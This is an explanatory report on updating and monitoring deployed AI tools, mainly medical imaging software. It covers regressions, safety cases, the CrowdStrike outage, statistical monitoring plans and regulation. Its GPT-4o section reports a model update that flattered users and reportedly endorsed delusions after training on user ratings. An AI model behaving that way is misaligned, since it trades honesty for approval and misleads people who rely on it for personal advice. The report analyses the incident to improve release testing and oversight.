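Suppose the provider has retrained the tool and wants to replace version 2.0 with version 2.1 in 100 hospitals. It first needs to identify the new version by more than its name, because somebody could alter a file and still call it "2.1". Engineers therefore calculate a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which in practice changes whenever anybody alters the file. The tool needs separate hashes for the trained model, the program that prepares the images, and the settings, such as the score above which the tool raises a flag. If the provider lowers that score, the tool flags more films even though the model stays the same. The provider cannot calculate a hash for the rented language model, because the file is on the supplier's computers. It can only ask the supplier to keep a particular version available and to promise not to alter it.

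The provider then analyses how much of the evidence behind the approval the change could undermine. Retraining puts every accuracy figure in doubt but leaves the evidence about the encryption of patients' data intact, unless the release also changes the encryption code. The law determines whether the change needs a new assessment, but the provider also needs the analysis to decide what to test.

A regression is something that worked before an update but not after it. To check for regressions, the provider runs the old and new versions on the same films and compares the results film by film. The test set should include films that earlier versions got wrong and later ones got right, because retraining can bring back old errors.

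If version 2.1 passes, the provider installs it in five of the 100 hospitals and waits. A crash or a tenfold rise in flags would show up within hours, but a rise in missed collapsed lungs probably would not. Five hospitals that each take 40,000 films a year take about 3,850 a week, of which about 38 show a collapsed lung. Version 2.0 would miss about two of the 38. If version 2.1 missed twice as many, the difference could easily be chance. Telling the two rates apart would take about two months, even if somebody discovered every miss.

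The provider also keeps version 2.0 ready for a rollback and writes down beforehand what would trigger one. This helps because people who have spent months on an update may be slow to admit that it is failing. A rollback restores the earlier software but does not undo the update's effects. For example, a patient may already have gone home with a collapsed lung that version 2.1 missed.

The log records which version and settings processed each film, and when, so the hospitals can use it to find that patient. Suppose the provider discovers after three weeks that version 2.1 misses collapses in patients who were lying down. The five hospitals have taken about 11,500 films by then, and they can use the log to pick out the affected ones and read them again. A regulator could also compare the hashes in the log with those on the certificate to see how long an unapproved version had been running.

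### How a better model makes new errors

Film-by-film comparison matters because an average can hide a lot of movement. Suppose an old model makes 500 errors on 10,000 cases and a new one makes 400. If the update fixed 300 of the old errors, 200 remain, so the other 200 errors must be new:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 |

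Half of the new model's errors are on cases that the old one got right, which researchers call negative flips. The new model may therefore be worse even though it makes fewer errors in total. If the 300 fixed errors were false alarms and the 200 new ones are missed collapses, most hospitals would rather keep the old model.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in several families of small open language models. Some of their results:

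| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder maths) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | HumanEval (programming) | +18.3 points | 17 of 67 (25.4%) |

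Sheng and Lu made each model always choose the most probable next word, so random variation between runs does not explain these flips. Lucky guesses probably explain some of them. Qwen2.5, which was not allowed to reason first, got only about 42% of the multiple-choice questions right, and a model that guessed correctly once may well guess wrongly after an update. The flips on multiple-choice questions were also concentrated among answers the old model had low confidence in. This link was weaker in maths and weaker still in programming, so luck probably does not explain all of the flips. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and are far smaller than today's leading ones, whose flip rates may differ.

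New errors can also appear when the language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures those that arise on individual queries when a developer replaces only the component that retrieves documents.

If a tool gives yes-or-no answers, its new errors are fairly quick to find, because the two versions disagree on every one of them. In the example above, the versions disagree on 500 of the 10,000 cases. A radiologist who read only those, at four minutes each, could find all 200 new errors in about 33 hours, compared with 667 hours for the whole set. The provider could do this before release, on a hospital's current films. This review would miss the 200 errors that both versions make.

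Developers can also try to prevent negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several methods, such as training the new model to imitate the old one, combining several models, or choosing between the old and new answers case by case. Sheng and Lu tried a version of the last method, sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. It clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points on the programming test, or about three of 164 problems, and they chose the warning signal for that trial after seeing the results. Reverting to the old model fixes some new errors but loses some of the new model's improvements.

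### Users who know the old version's weak spots

A more accurate model can leave its users worse off if they had learned when to distrust the old one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, first showed this in an experiment. People worked through 150 rounds with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85% of the time. Teams improved when the new system was compatible with what people had learned about the old one's errors, but when it made errors where people had not learned to expect them, they did worse than teams that had received no update.

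The same thing can happen in the 10,000-case example. Suppose the cases are X-rays, and 400 of the old model's 500 errors are on X-rays of patients with emphysema, whose damaged lungs can look collapsed. A radiologist who has learned this rereads those X-rays and catches three-quarters of the errors. She trusts the model on the others and catches none of the errors there, so 200 errors get past her in total. The new model makes only 200 errors on emphysema X-rays, but it makes 200 new errors on the others. She now catches 150 errors and misses 250, so 25% more errors get past her even though the model makes 20% fewer.

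In the experiment, the teams' performance settled again after the disruption, so part of the loss came from having to relearn when the AI was wrong. They relearned fairly quickly because the AI was wrong in about one round in seven. Relearning would take far longer with errors as rare as the X-ray tool's. Sheng and Lu did not study users, but their counts suggest that the places where a language model fails can change a lot between two versions of the same model.

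Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) note in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that the more closely a new model has to match the old one, the more accuracy it loses. They reduced this loss by tuning the model to each user, with improvements of around 20% on average and up to 300% for some people. A certifier of medical software would face a different model for every radiologist under this approach, though it may suit a movie recommender. Compatibility also matters only to people who check the model's output. If the radiologist had stopped rereading films, the update would reduce the errors that got past her from 500 to 400. For those who do check, the easiest remedy is for the provider to say where the new version makes errors that the old one did not.

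### Safety cases with working alarms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a company never updates it, it goes out of date for the same reasons a certificate does. Engineers therefore try to keep a safety case "living" by tying its claims to measurements that continue after release.

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around this idea. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument and calls for safety performance indicators. Edge Case Research (2020), a company that helped develop the standard, says these indicators should show whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether data from the road look as expected.

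An indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to one claim in the argument. For example, a robotaxi company claims that its cars leave cyclists enough room. It measures how often a car passes within a metre of a cyclist, and sets the threshold at once in 10,000 overtakes. If the rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt. The company then has to find the cause, and might meanwhile keep the cars off roads with many cyclists.

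Such an indicator can give a warning years before the accident figures do. Suppose the fleet overtakes 100,000 cyclists a month and normally passes five of them too closely. An update triples that rate, so the company records about 15 close passes in the first month, above the threshold of ten. Collisions are much rarer, perhaps one in ten million overtakes. Even if the update tripled that rate too, the fleet would hit a cyclist only about once in three years. The warning is useful only if close passes predict collisions, which the company also has to check.

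The X-ray tool could have indicators of its own:

| Claim in the safety case | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's films resemble those in the approval tests | Any film from an untested type of detector | Radiologists get a warning, and the provider tests the tool on that detector |
| Nobody treats the absence of a flag as a diagnosis | More than 1% of patients with unflagged films go home before a radiologist has read them | The hospital suspends the tool in that department |
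| The tool is running the approved version | Any film processed under a hash that is not on the certificate | The provider restores the approved version |

The first two would reveal the new detector and the night doctors' habit. The hospital could collect the data for both automatically, since X-ray files normally record the equipment used and hospital systems record when patients leave.

Underwriters Laboratories, the organisation behind UL 4600, says the standard sets no pass marks and no acceptable level of risk. This is the weak point, because a company could choose a threshold that its cars will never cross, or raise one after they cross it. An outside assessor should at least have to agree to the original thresholds and any later changes.

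### Continuous monitoring under FedRAMP

The US government is replacing its system for monitoring approved software. FedRAMP, its cloud security programme, certifies online services so that federal agencies can use them. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the older procedure for updates. The provider first discussed the change with the agency and, unless they agreed that it was routine, had to file a change request and engage an assessor. FedRAMP (2026) argued in February that telling agencies about changes, instead of asking them first, would reduce their workload and get them new capabilities sooner.

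The new rules came out in June 2026, and services that already have a certificate must start following those on changes from January 2027, with a grace period for some. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes like this:

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary patches, or new signatures for security software | No notice |
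| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | An AI feature that uses agencies' data in a new way | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
| Change of certification class | Moving the service to a different class | Get a new assessment |

The provider decides which type a change is, as manufacturers do under the FDA's rules. It has to explain its choice in any notice, supply an impact analysis and name the person who approved the change. For routine changes, it keeps a record that FedRAMP can ask to see. In an emergency, it can make the change before completing the paperwork.

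FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) also requires providers to send agencies a report every three months that lists recent and planned changes and any reportable incidents, or states that there were none. Agencies have to read every report, so an agency that uses 100 services would have 400 to read each year. FedRAMP asks providers to spread out their reporting dates so that hundreds of reports do not arrive in the same week.

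Some checks depend less on the provider's account. For certain services, an independent assessor must examine the security measures every year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to look at the measures themselves, including code where appropriate, and not just at documents or screenshots. TÜV's audits of PIP included no such check.

FedRAMP has also put deadlines on its demands. In June, FedRAMP (2026) said that the monthly scans for security holes that most services relied on were insufficient. Stricter rules apply from 7 December 2026, and services that still do not follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certificates. In July, FedRAMP tested whether providers answered messages sent to their security mailboxes. A provider that cannot be reached in an emergency is dangerous, and this test is an easy way to find one. FedRAMP (2026) gave providers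 that failed until 4 August to submit a plan for fixing the problem, or they would lose their certificates the next day.

All of this concerns security. If a provider adds a new model to an approved AI service, agencies learn about it within ten business days, but nobody has to show that its answers are as good as the old model's.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Certification can cover a program without covering the files that control its behaviour, as it did with the Falcon sensor from the security company CrowdStrike. The sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, to watch for attacks, and one error there can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike put every new release of the sensor through a Microsoft certification programme. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), those tests used the latest content files at the time, which contain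 patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike could send out new content files whenever attackers changed their methods, without changing the certified code or repeating the certification.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could handle a new type of pattern. The type's definition required 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Testers missed the mismatch because their test patterns accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read that position. The first patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers also accepted anything there, and they worked.

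On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a specific value in the 21st position. An automatic checker passed it, on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the release relied on testing done in March. The faulty file was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices.

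CrowdStrike's rollback was fast, but it could not help computers that crashed again before downloading the corrected file, and staff had to repair many of those by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to be back online.

An inspector who compared the sensor's hash with the certified version that morning would have found nothing wrong, because the code was the same. The content file should have counted as part of the running version. A staged release would have limited the damage even without a better test. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of eight million.

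The company now releases content in stages, tests each new pattern more thoroughly, and lets customers choose when to receive updates. It also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Staged releases make some customers wait longer for protection against a new attack, but an hour's wait would usually be worth it, given the damage a faulty file can do.

Under FedRAMP's new rules, updating security software's signatures is a routine change that needs no notice, and a content update like CrowdStrike's would probably be treated the same way. This seems reasonable, because an agency could not have spotted the missing 21st value in a notice. CrowdStrike could have found it by running the new file on a test computer.

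### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small group of users first. The update still made the model too eager to please, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described reports of it supporting outright delusions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI followed this short statement with a much fuller one, which the programmer Simon Willison compared to a good software outage report, except that the fault was in an AI's personality (Willison, 2025).

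OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version's results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which are standard sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. Results also looked good in the A/B test, which measured the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

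OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. The test results were good, though, and the company released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would do well.

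The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. People who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice therefore had no particular reason to be more careful that weekend.

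OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the figures look good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. The promise to block releases over bad behaviour matters most, because the staff who objected had no measurement to support them. But it will be hard to keep, since some tester will probably find something slightly off about almost every new model, and the company cannot block every release.

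### What does not carry over to AI

CrowdStrike missed a requirement that fits in one sentence, which is that the sensor must supply as many values as the pattern expects. A computer can check this before every release. Nobody can write a similar rule for "does not flatter users", because the same praise may be fair for one business plan and harmful for another. Conventional software is rarely specified in full either, but many of its dangerous faults break rules that people can write down.

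AI developers therefore have to test examples and generalise from them. If 1,000 varied test conversations contain no serious flattery, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, 1.5 million of those conversations would contain serious flattery. The test conversations also have to resemble what people really ask. OpenAI said that it had not fully recognised how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

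Small changes to a model are also harder to contain than small changes to ordinary software. An engineer who edits one function in an ordinary program can usually trace which other parts use it and retest them. A tiny mistake can still crash millions of computers, as the missing 21st value did, but CrowdStrike could explain the crash step by step. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout a model, so it can affect any answer. OpenAI could offer only an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the flattery. A provider can test the finished combination before release, but to find out which of five changes caused a fault, it might have to retrain the model with up to 26 combinations of two or more.

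This makes change impact analysis much weaker for AI. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict which correct answers an update would break, but no signal worked best across all tasks and updates.

Version identity, staged release, rollback and logs carry over better to AI systems, because they work even if nobody understands why the model behaves as it does. But somebody still has to notice that something is wrong, which can take months when errors are rare.

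## How to measure performance after approval

A hospital will notice that the X-ray tool has got worse only if somebody counts its errors. That person also has to decide beforehand what to count and how many errors are too many, because it is easy to explain away a bad month afterwards. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals mostly monitor AI by hand, sporadically and after trouble has begun. They would replace this with statistical tests whose error rates are known in advance. A monitoring plan for the X-ray tool needs six decisions:

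| Decision | A reasonable choice for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| What to measure | The share of collapsed lungs it flags (its sensitivity) and the share of healthy films it flags wrongly |
| Where the true answers come from | Final diagnoses, and second readings by a radiologist who has not seen the tool's output |
| Which cases to check | Every collapse in the hospital's records, plus a random sample of unflagged films |
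| When to raise an alarm | When a running score of misses reaches a limit fixed in advance |
| How to split the results | By hospital, type of detector, bedside or department film, and patient group |
| Who acts | A named radiologist who can suspend the tool the same day, and a named group that decides when to restart it |

Overall accuracy is nearly useless for measuring performance on rare conditions. The tool classifies 95% of films correctly, but it would classify 99% correctly if it never raised a flag, because only one film in a hundred shows a collapse.

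### True answers that arrive late or never

When the tool flags a film, a radiologist soon checks whether it was right. But when both miss a collapsed lung, the hospital learns of the error only if the patient gets worse and returns. Some patients go to another hospital instead, and some small collapses heal before anyone finds them.

These gaps make the tool seem more sensitive than it is. Suppose 100 patients have collapsed lungs and the tool, now working with the new detector, flags 80 of them. If the hospital eventually discovers 10 of the 20 misses, it will record 80 flags for 90 collapses, a sensitivity of 89%. If it follows up only the flagged patients, it will record 80 flags for 80 collapses, a sensitivity of 100%.

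Second readings can fill some of the gaps, provided the second reader does not know the tool's conclusion and so cannot be swayed by it.

Some tools also change the outcome they predict. If software warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the nurses prevent it, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm, so the software appears less accurate the better the nurses respond. The hospital could get a fair comparison by running the software for some patients without showing staff the warnings, but those patients would lose the benefit of them.

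### Why watching the films is not enough

It is tempting to monitor the films themselves, because they are available at once. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a hospital's data can change, and a check on the inputs handles them differently:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. The new X-ray detector is an example. Software can spot it on the first day, but cannot tell from the films alone whether the tool now makes more mistakes. Another new detector might make no difference.
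- In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common. If collapsed lungs become twice as frequent, the tool's flags will rise even though it works as well as before.
- In concept drift, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. Suppose the hospital adopts a guideline that counts tiny collapses its doctors used to ignore. The films look exactly as they did, so a check on them finds nothing, but the tool now misses many cases that doctors want to know about.

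Counting the tool's flags does not solve the problem either. With the old detector, the tool raised about 590 flags per 10,000 films, 95 of them correct. With the new detector, it raises about 575, 80 of them correct. Chance alone moves the total by about 24 in either direction, so nobody would notice a drop of about 15.

An alarm about the inputs is still a good reason to collect true answers quickly. But a hospital that collects them only after such an alarm will miss the problem with the guideline.

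### How many patients it takes

Suppose a different tool won approval by catching 90% of collapsed lungs, and a hospital wants to know if this falls to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed collapses it needs is

*n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²*

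where *p₀* is the old sensitivity and *p₁* the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With 0.90 and 0.85, the top of the fraction is about 0.794. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 250.

With 250 collapses, the tool should miss about 25 if it still works as approved and about 37 if it has declined. The hospital would raise the alarm at around 33. However, only one patient in a hundred has a collapsed lung, so the hospital has to follow up about 25,000 patients to find 250 collapses. The time this takes depends on its size:

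| | Films a year | Collapses a year | Time to collect 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small hospital | 5,000 | 50 | 5 years |
| The imaginary hospital | 40,000 | 400 | 7½ months |
| 20 small hospitals together | 100,000 | 1,000 | 3 months |
| 100 hospitals like the imaginary one | 4 million | 40,000 | 2 to 3 days |

A small hospital therefore cannot detect a fall of this size by itself. If the provider releases a new version every year, the version being tested will be replaced long before the five years are up. Bigger falls are much easier to detect. A hospital needs only about 27 collapses to notice that the original X-ray tool has dropped from 95% to 80%, and the small hospital sees that many in six or seven months.

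Pooling data shortens the wait but can hide a local fault. If one of the 20 small hospitals installs the new detector, the group's overall sensitivity drops only from 95% to 94.25%. Several members may have bought the same detector, so the group should also compare films by detector type.

Each further split leaves fewer cases in each group and adds another chance of a false alarm. If a fifth of the imaginary hospital's collapses appear on bedside films, the hospital needs about three years to collect 250 of them. If it tests 20 groups separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many tests, but a hospital should also choose a few groups to test where it has reason to expect trouble.

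Very large pools have the opposite problem, because with 40,000 collapses a year even a trivial change will be statistically significant. Dolin and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether performance has fallen by more than a margin that matters to patients, which doctors should set in advance.

### A running score of misses

A hospital that waits for 250 collapses before looking at the results may leave a serious fault undetected for months. If it repeats an ordinary test every week, false alarms will pile up. Control charts avoid both problems by updating a score after every case. One of the best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. For the X-ray tool, the score after the *n*th confirmed collapse is

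*Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + wₙ)*

where *wₙ* is +13 if the tool missed that collapse and −1 if it caught it. The score starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long good spell cannot build up credit that would hide a later decline. The hospital raises the alarm when the score reaches 70.

The weights come from comparing the miss rate at approval, 5% of collapses, with a rate of 10%. A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. A catch is slightly less likely (0.90 against 0.95), and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.054. A miss therefore adds about 13 times as much to the score as a catch subtracts. If a miss adds 13 points and a catch subtracts 1, a score of 20 rises to 38 when the tool misses two of the next ten collapses (20 + 26 − 8).

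The chart's average delays depend on how well the tool is working:

| True sensitivity | Collapses before an alarm, on average | Time in the imaginary hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as approved) | About 2,700 | Nearly 7 years |
| 90% | About 150 | 4½ months |
| 80% (new detector) | About 40 | 5 weeks |

In those five weeks, the tool would miss about eight collapses, compared with two at its approved rate. Lowering the limit to 50 points would trigger the alarm sooner, after about 28 collapses, but would cause a false alarm about every two years instead of every seven. The right limit depends on how staff respond to an alarm. A false alarm causes little disruption if they read 100 extra films, but far more if they suspend the tool until the provider has had it recertified.

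These figures assume that the hospital finds every miss promptly. If half of the misses are never found, the apparent miss rate with the new detector is 11% instead of 20%, and the average wait for an alarm grows from five weeks to nearly four months. Better statistics cannot make up for misses that nobody finds, so a hospital with limited money should usually pay for second readings first.

### When no radiologist reads the film

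Missing answers become a much bigger problem if an AI system reports films by itself. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal for the UK in which the AI reports the films it judges normal and radiologists read the rest. The proposal is attractive because an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Oxipit already has European approval for a product of this kind, but the practice is currently illegal in the UK because a human must sign off each report.

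In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, developers could set such systems to catch more than 99% of abnormal films. At that setting, the systems recognised only 28% to 67% of normal films as normal, so radiologists would still have to read between a third and nearly three-quarters of the normal films.

Hospitals usually check an AI system by reviewing cases where it and the radiologist disagree. This check can't find the AI's misses if no radiologist reads the film. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the films the AI labels normal. They doubt that adverse event reports would be enough, because people report so few problems with medical devices.

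The films for review have to be selected at random. Under the proposal, doctors could also ask a radiologist to review a particular film, and they would probably do so when a patient looked sicker than the report suggested. These requests would help those patients, but they would not show how often the AI is wrong about the others. Radiologists should also receive the randomly selected films mixed in with their ordinary work, without a label showing that the AI has passed them.

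Suppose the AI reports 20,000 films a year as normal in one hospital, and radiologists reread a random 5%, or 1,000 films. At four minutes each, that takes about 67 hours a year. To tell a miss rate of one in 2,000 from one in 500, with roughly the same error risks as before, they would need about 2,800 films, which would take nearly three years. If 20 such hospitals pooled their results, they would have enough films in under two months, after about nine hours' work each. The number of films needed would be somewhat higher in practice, because radiologists also overlook some of the AI's misses.

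The hospitals could learn more from the same number of rereads by using the AI's scores. Films that the AI only narrowly classed as normal are more likely to contain an abnormality it missed, so radiologists might reread half of those and 2% of the others. Each miss found in the first group would then count as two and each miss in the second as 50, so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias the estimate.

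Rereading also helps the radiologists. Nash and colleagues worry that those who see only abnormal films may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like, and that trainees may never develop it. They suggest giving both groups some of the films the AI has passed as normal.

### How many approved devices have a monitoring plan

According to a widely repeated figure, only 9% of AI devices approved in the United States have a plan for monitoring after approval. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bennett, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI for heart ultrasound, took the figure from Dolin and colleagues.

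The figure originally measured only the share of public approval summaries that contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. In *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) found such a study in 62 (9.0%) of the summaries for 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023.

A maker can monitor its product for years without running a formal study, or run one study and then stop. The public summaries are also an incomplete record of what makers do. Nearly all of these devices were moderate-risk, and the FDA does not require 510(k) summaries to include a monitoring plan. The true share of makers that monitor their devices properly could be well above 9%, or below it if some of the 62 studies never took place.

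The figure does show that a buyer can learn little from public documents. Muralidharan and colleagues found that 63% of the same summaries gave no sample size for the tests before approval and 78% gave no demographic data. A hospital that wants to compare its own results with those tests often cannot find out which patients the tests included.

### What regulators now ask for

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems actively, following a written plan, rather than wait for complaints. The data can come from deployers, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. Makers of medical devices may build this into the monitoring that medical device law already requires. Article 72 specifies no measure, sample size or alarm limit, so a provider could formally comply with a plan that would take five years to detect a fall in performance. The Commission could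 prevent this in its forthcoming guidance by asking providers to state the smallest decline their plan would detect and how long that would take.

The FDA has asked twice for advice on measuring performance after approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's request of 30 September 2025 covered performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and the events that should prompt a reassessment. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* had already argued for repeated local monitoring. Local monitoring suits the X-ray example, in which the fault lies in one hospital's equipment.

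The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI went further, describing three kinds of monitoring, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The maker could periodically repeat its pre-approval tests and apply the same pass marks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for drift. These would catch different problems. Repeating a fixed test every night would quickly reveal that a supplier had swapped the language model in the X-ray tool, but not that the hospital had changed its detector, because the test films would stay the same.

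The paper also discusses whether software could do some of the supervising. An AI judge could read every draft report, which no radiologist has time to do. But if it resembles the model it supervises, it may miss the same errors, so clinicians would still need to check a random sample of its verdicts.

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices approved, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before approval covers one version of the device and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Both points are right, but monitoring detects a fault only after the tool has made errors on real patients. In a small hospital, the chart described above would take about ten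 months to show the effect of the new detector. Doctors may also trust an approved device as much as before, without knowing that the approval now rests on less evidence. The trade makes most sense where errors are frequent, quick to discover and easy to correct.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is meant as a basis for discussion. It proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the monitoring ideas may require such powers. She adds that FDA guidance already allows data collected after approval to settle some remaining doubts, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant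 to accept this.

In November 2026 ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, said the FDA had given the organisation a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part, and wants to measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker did not mention a timetable, the contract's value or any participating hospitals, so it is too early to tell whether the project will be large enough to detect modest declines in performance.

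In Great Britain, stricter monitoring rules took effect in June 2025 and require medical device makers to have a surveillance plan. Nash and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the device regulator, the MHRA, also planned clearer standards for monitoring AI. NICE's October draft guidance on prostate tools went furthest in practice, because it would make continued use depend on new evidence.

### Whether makers need new duties

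The FDA's 2025 request drew more than 100 comments, and hospitals and device makers disagreed about who should do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to set monitoring standards for makers, including performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. The requirements would grow with the risk, from occasional retesting to continuous surveillance. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to be responsible, according to MedTech Dive. Hospitals and doctors' groups made the same argument about generative AI a year later, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

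Device makers replied that they already have such duties. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the trade association AdvaMed wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality management rules instead of creating a new framework for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed the relevant parts of ISO 13485, the international standard behind the American rules. Those parts cover collecting feedback, handling complaints, controlling faulty products and making improvements. AdvaMed also argued that no single approach to monitoring would suit every device. This is a fair point, because the maker of a tool that detects a very rare disease could not meet a rule that required 250 confirmed cases.

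But the existing rules let the maker decide what to measure, and much of the information they produce depends on somebody noticing a fault. A radiologist who does not see that the X-ray tool has missed a collapse will not complain about it. Lenz identifies another gap. If the design changes after release, the quality rules require the maker to verify the device again, but performance can drift without a design change.

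The manufacturers' association also suggested, less convincingly, that frozen models, which it called "locked", may be less risky and may not need monitoring after approval. The X-ray tool is locked, but it still got worse when the hospital changed its detector, because locking a model prevents only one cause of decline.

The hospitals' position also has a weakness, because a maker cannot calculate its tool's sensitivity without the final diagnoses that hospitals hold. A duty on makers alone would fail unless hospitals had to supply that data. The most workable division is for the maker to design the monitoring, pool the results and publish them, while each hospital supplies diagnoses, reports equipment changes and keeps the power to suspend the tool. Existing quality systems could handle all of this, so the makers may be right that no separate framework is needed. The FDA would still have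 to require a stated measure and alarm limit, and regular results.

Patients asked for attention to how errors affect them, which neither side had emphasised. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, said in comments quoted by MedTech Dive that people experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care. A chart of missed collapses would not show these effects. If the tool's false flags doubled, its sensitivity would be unchanged, but many more healthy patients might need a second scan.

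The argument over generative AI will probably last longer. MedTech Dive reported that the August 2026 paper would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Who pays, and what a small hospital can do

Reading 25,000 films at four minutes each takes about 1,667 hours, or roughly ten months of a radiologist's time. If every hospital did this for every AI tool, monitoring could easily take more time than the tools save. If 100 hospitals shared the work for one tool, each would contribute about 17 hours.

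If makers have to organise the monitoring, hospitals will probably still pay for part of it through higher prices. The American Hospital Association says makers have often passed on FDA application fees this way. Higher prices would at least spread the cost over every user, so no hospital could benefit from the results without contributing. But the maker would be paying for evidence against its own product, so an independent body should choose the sample or at least audit it.

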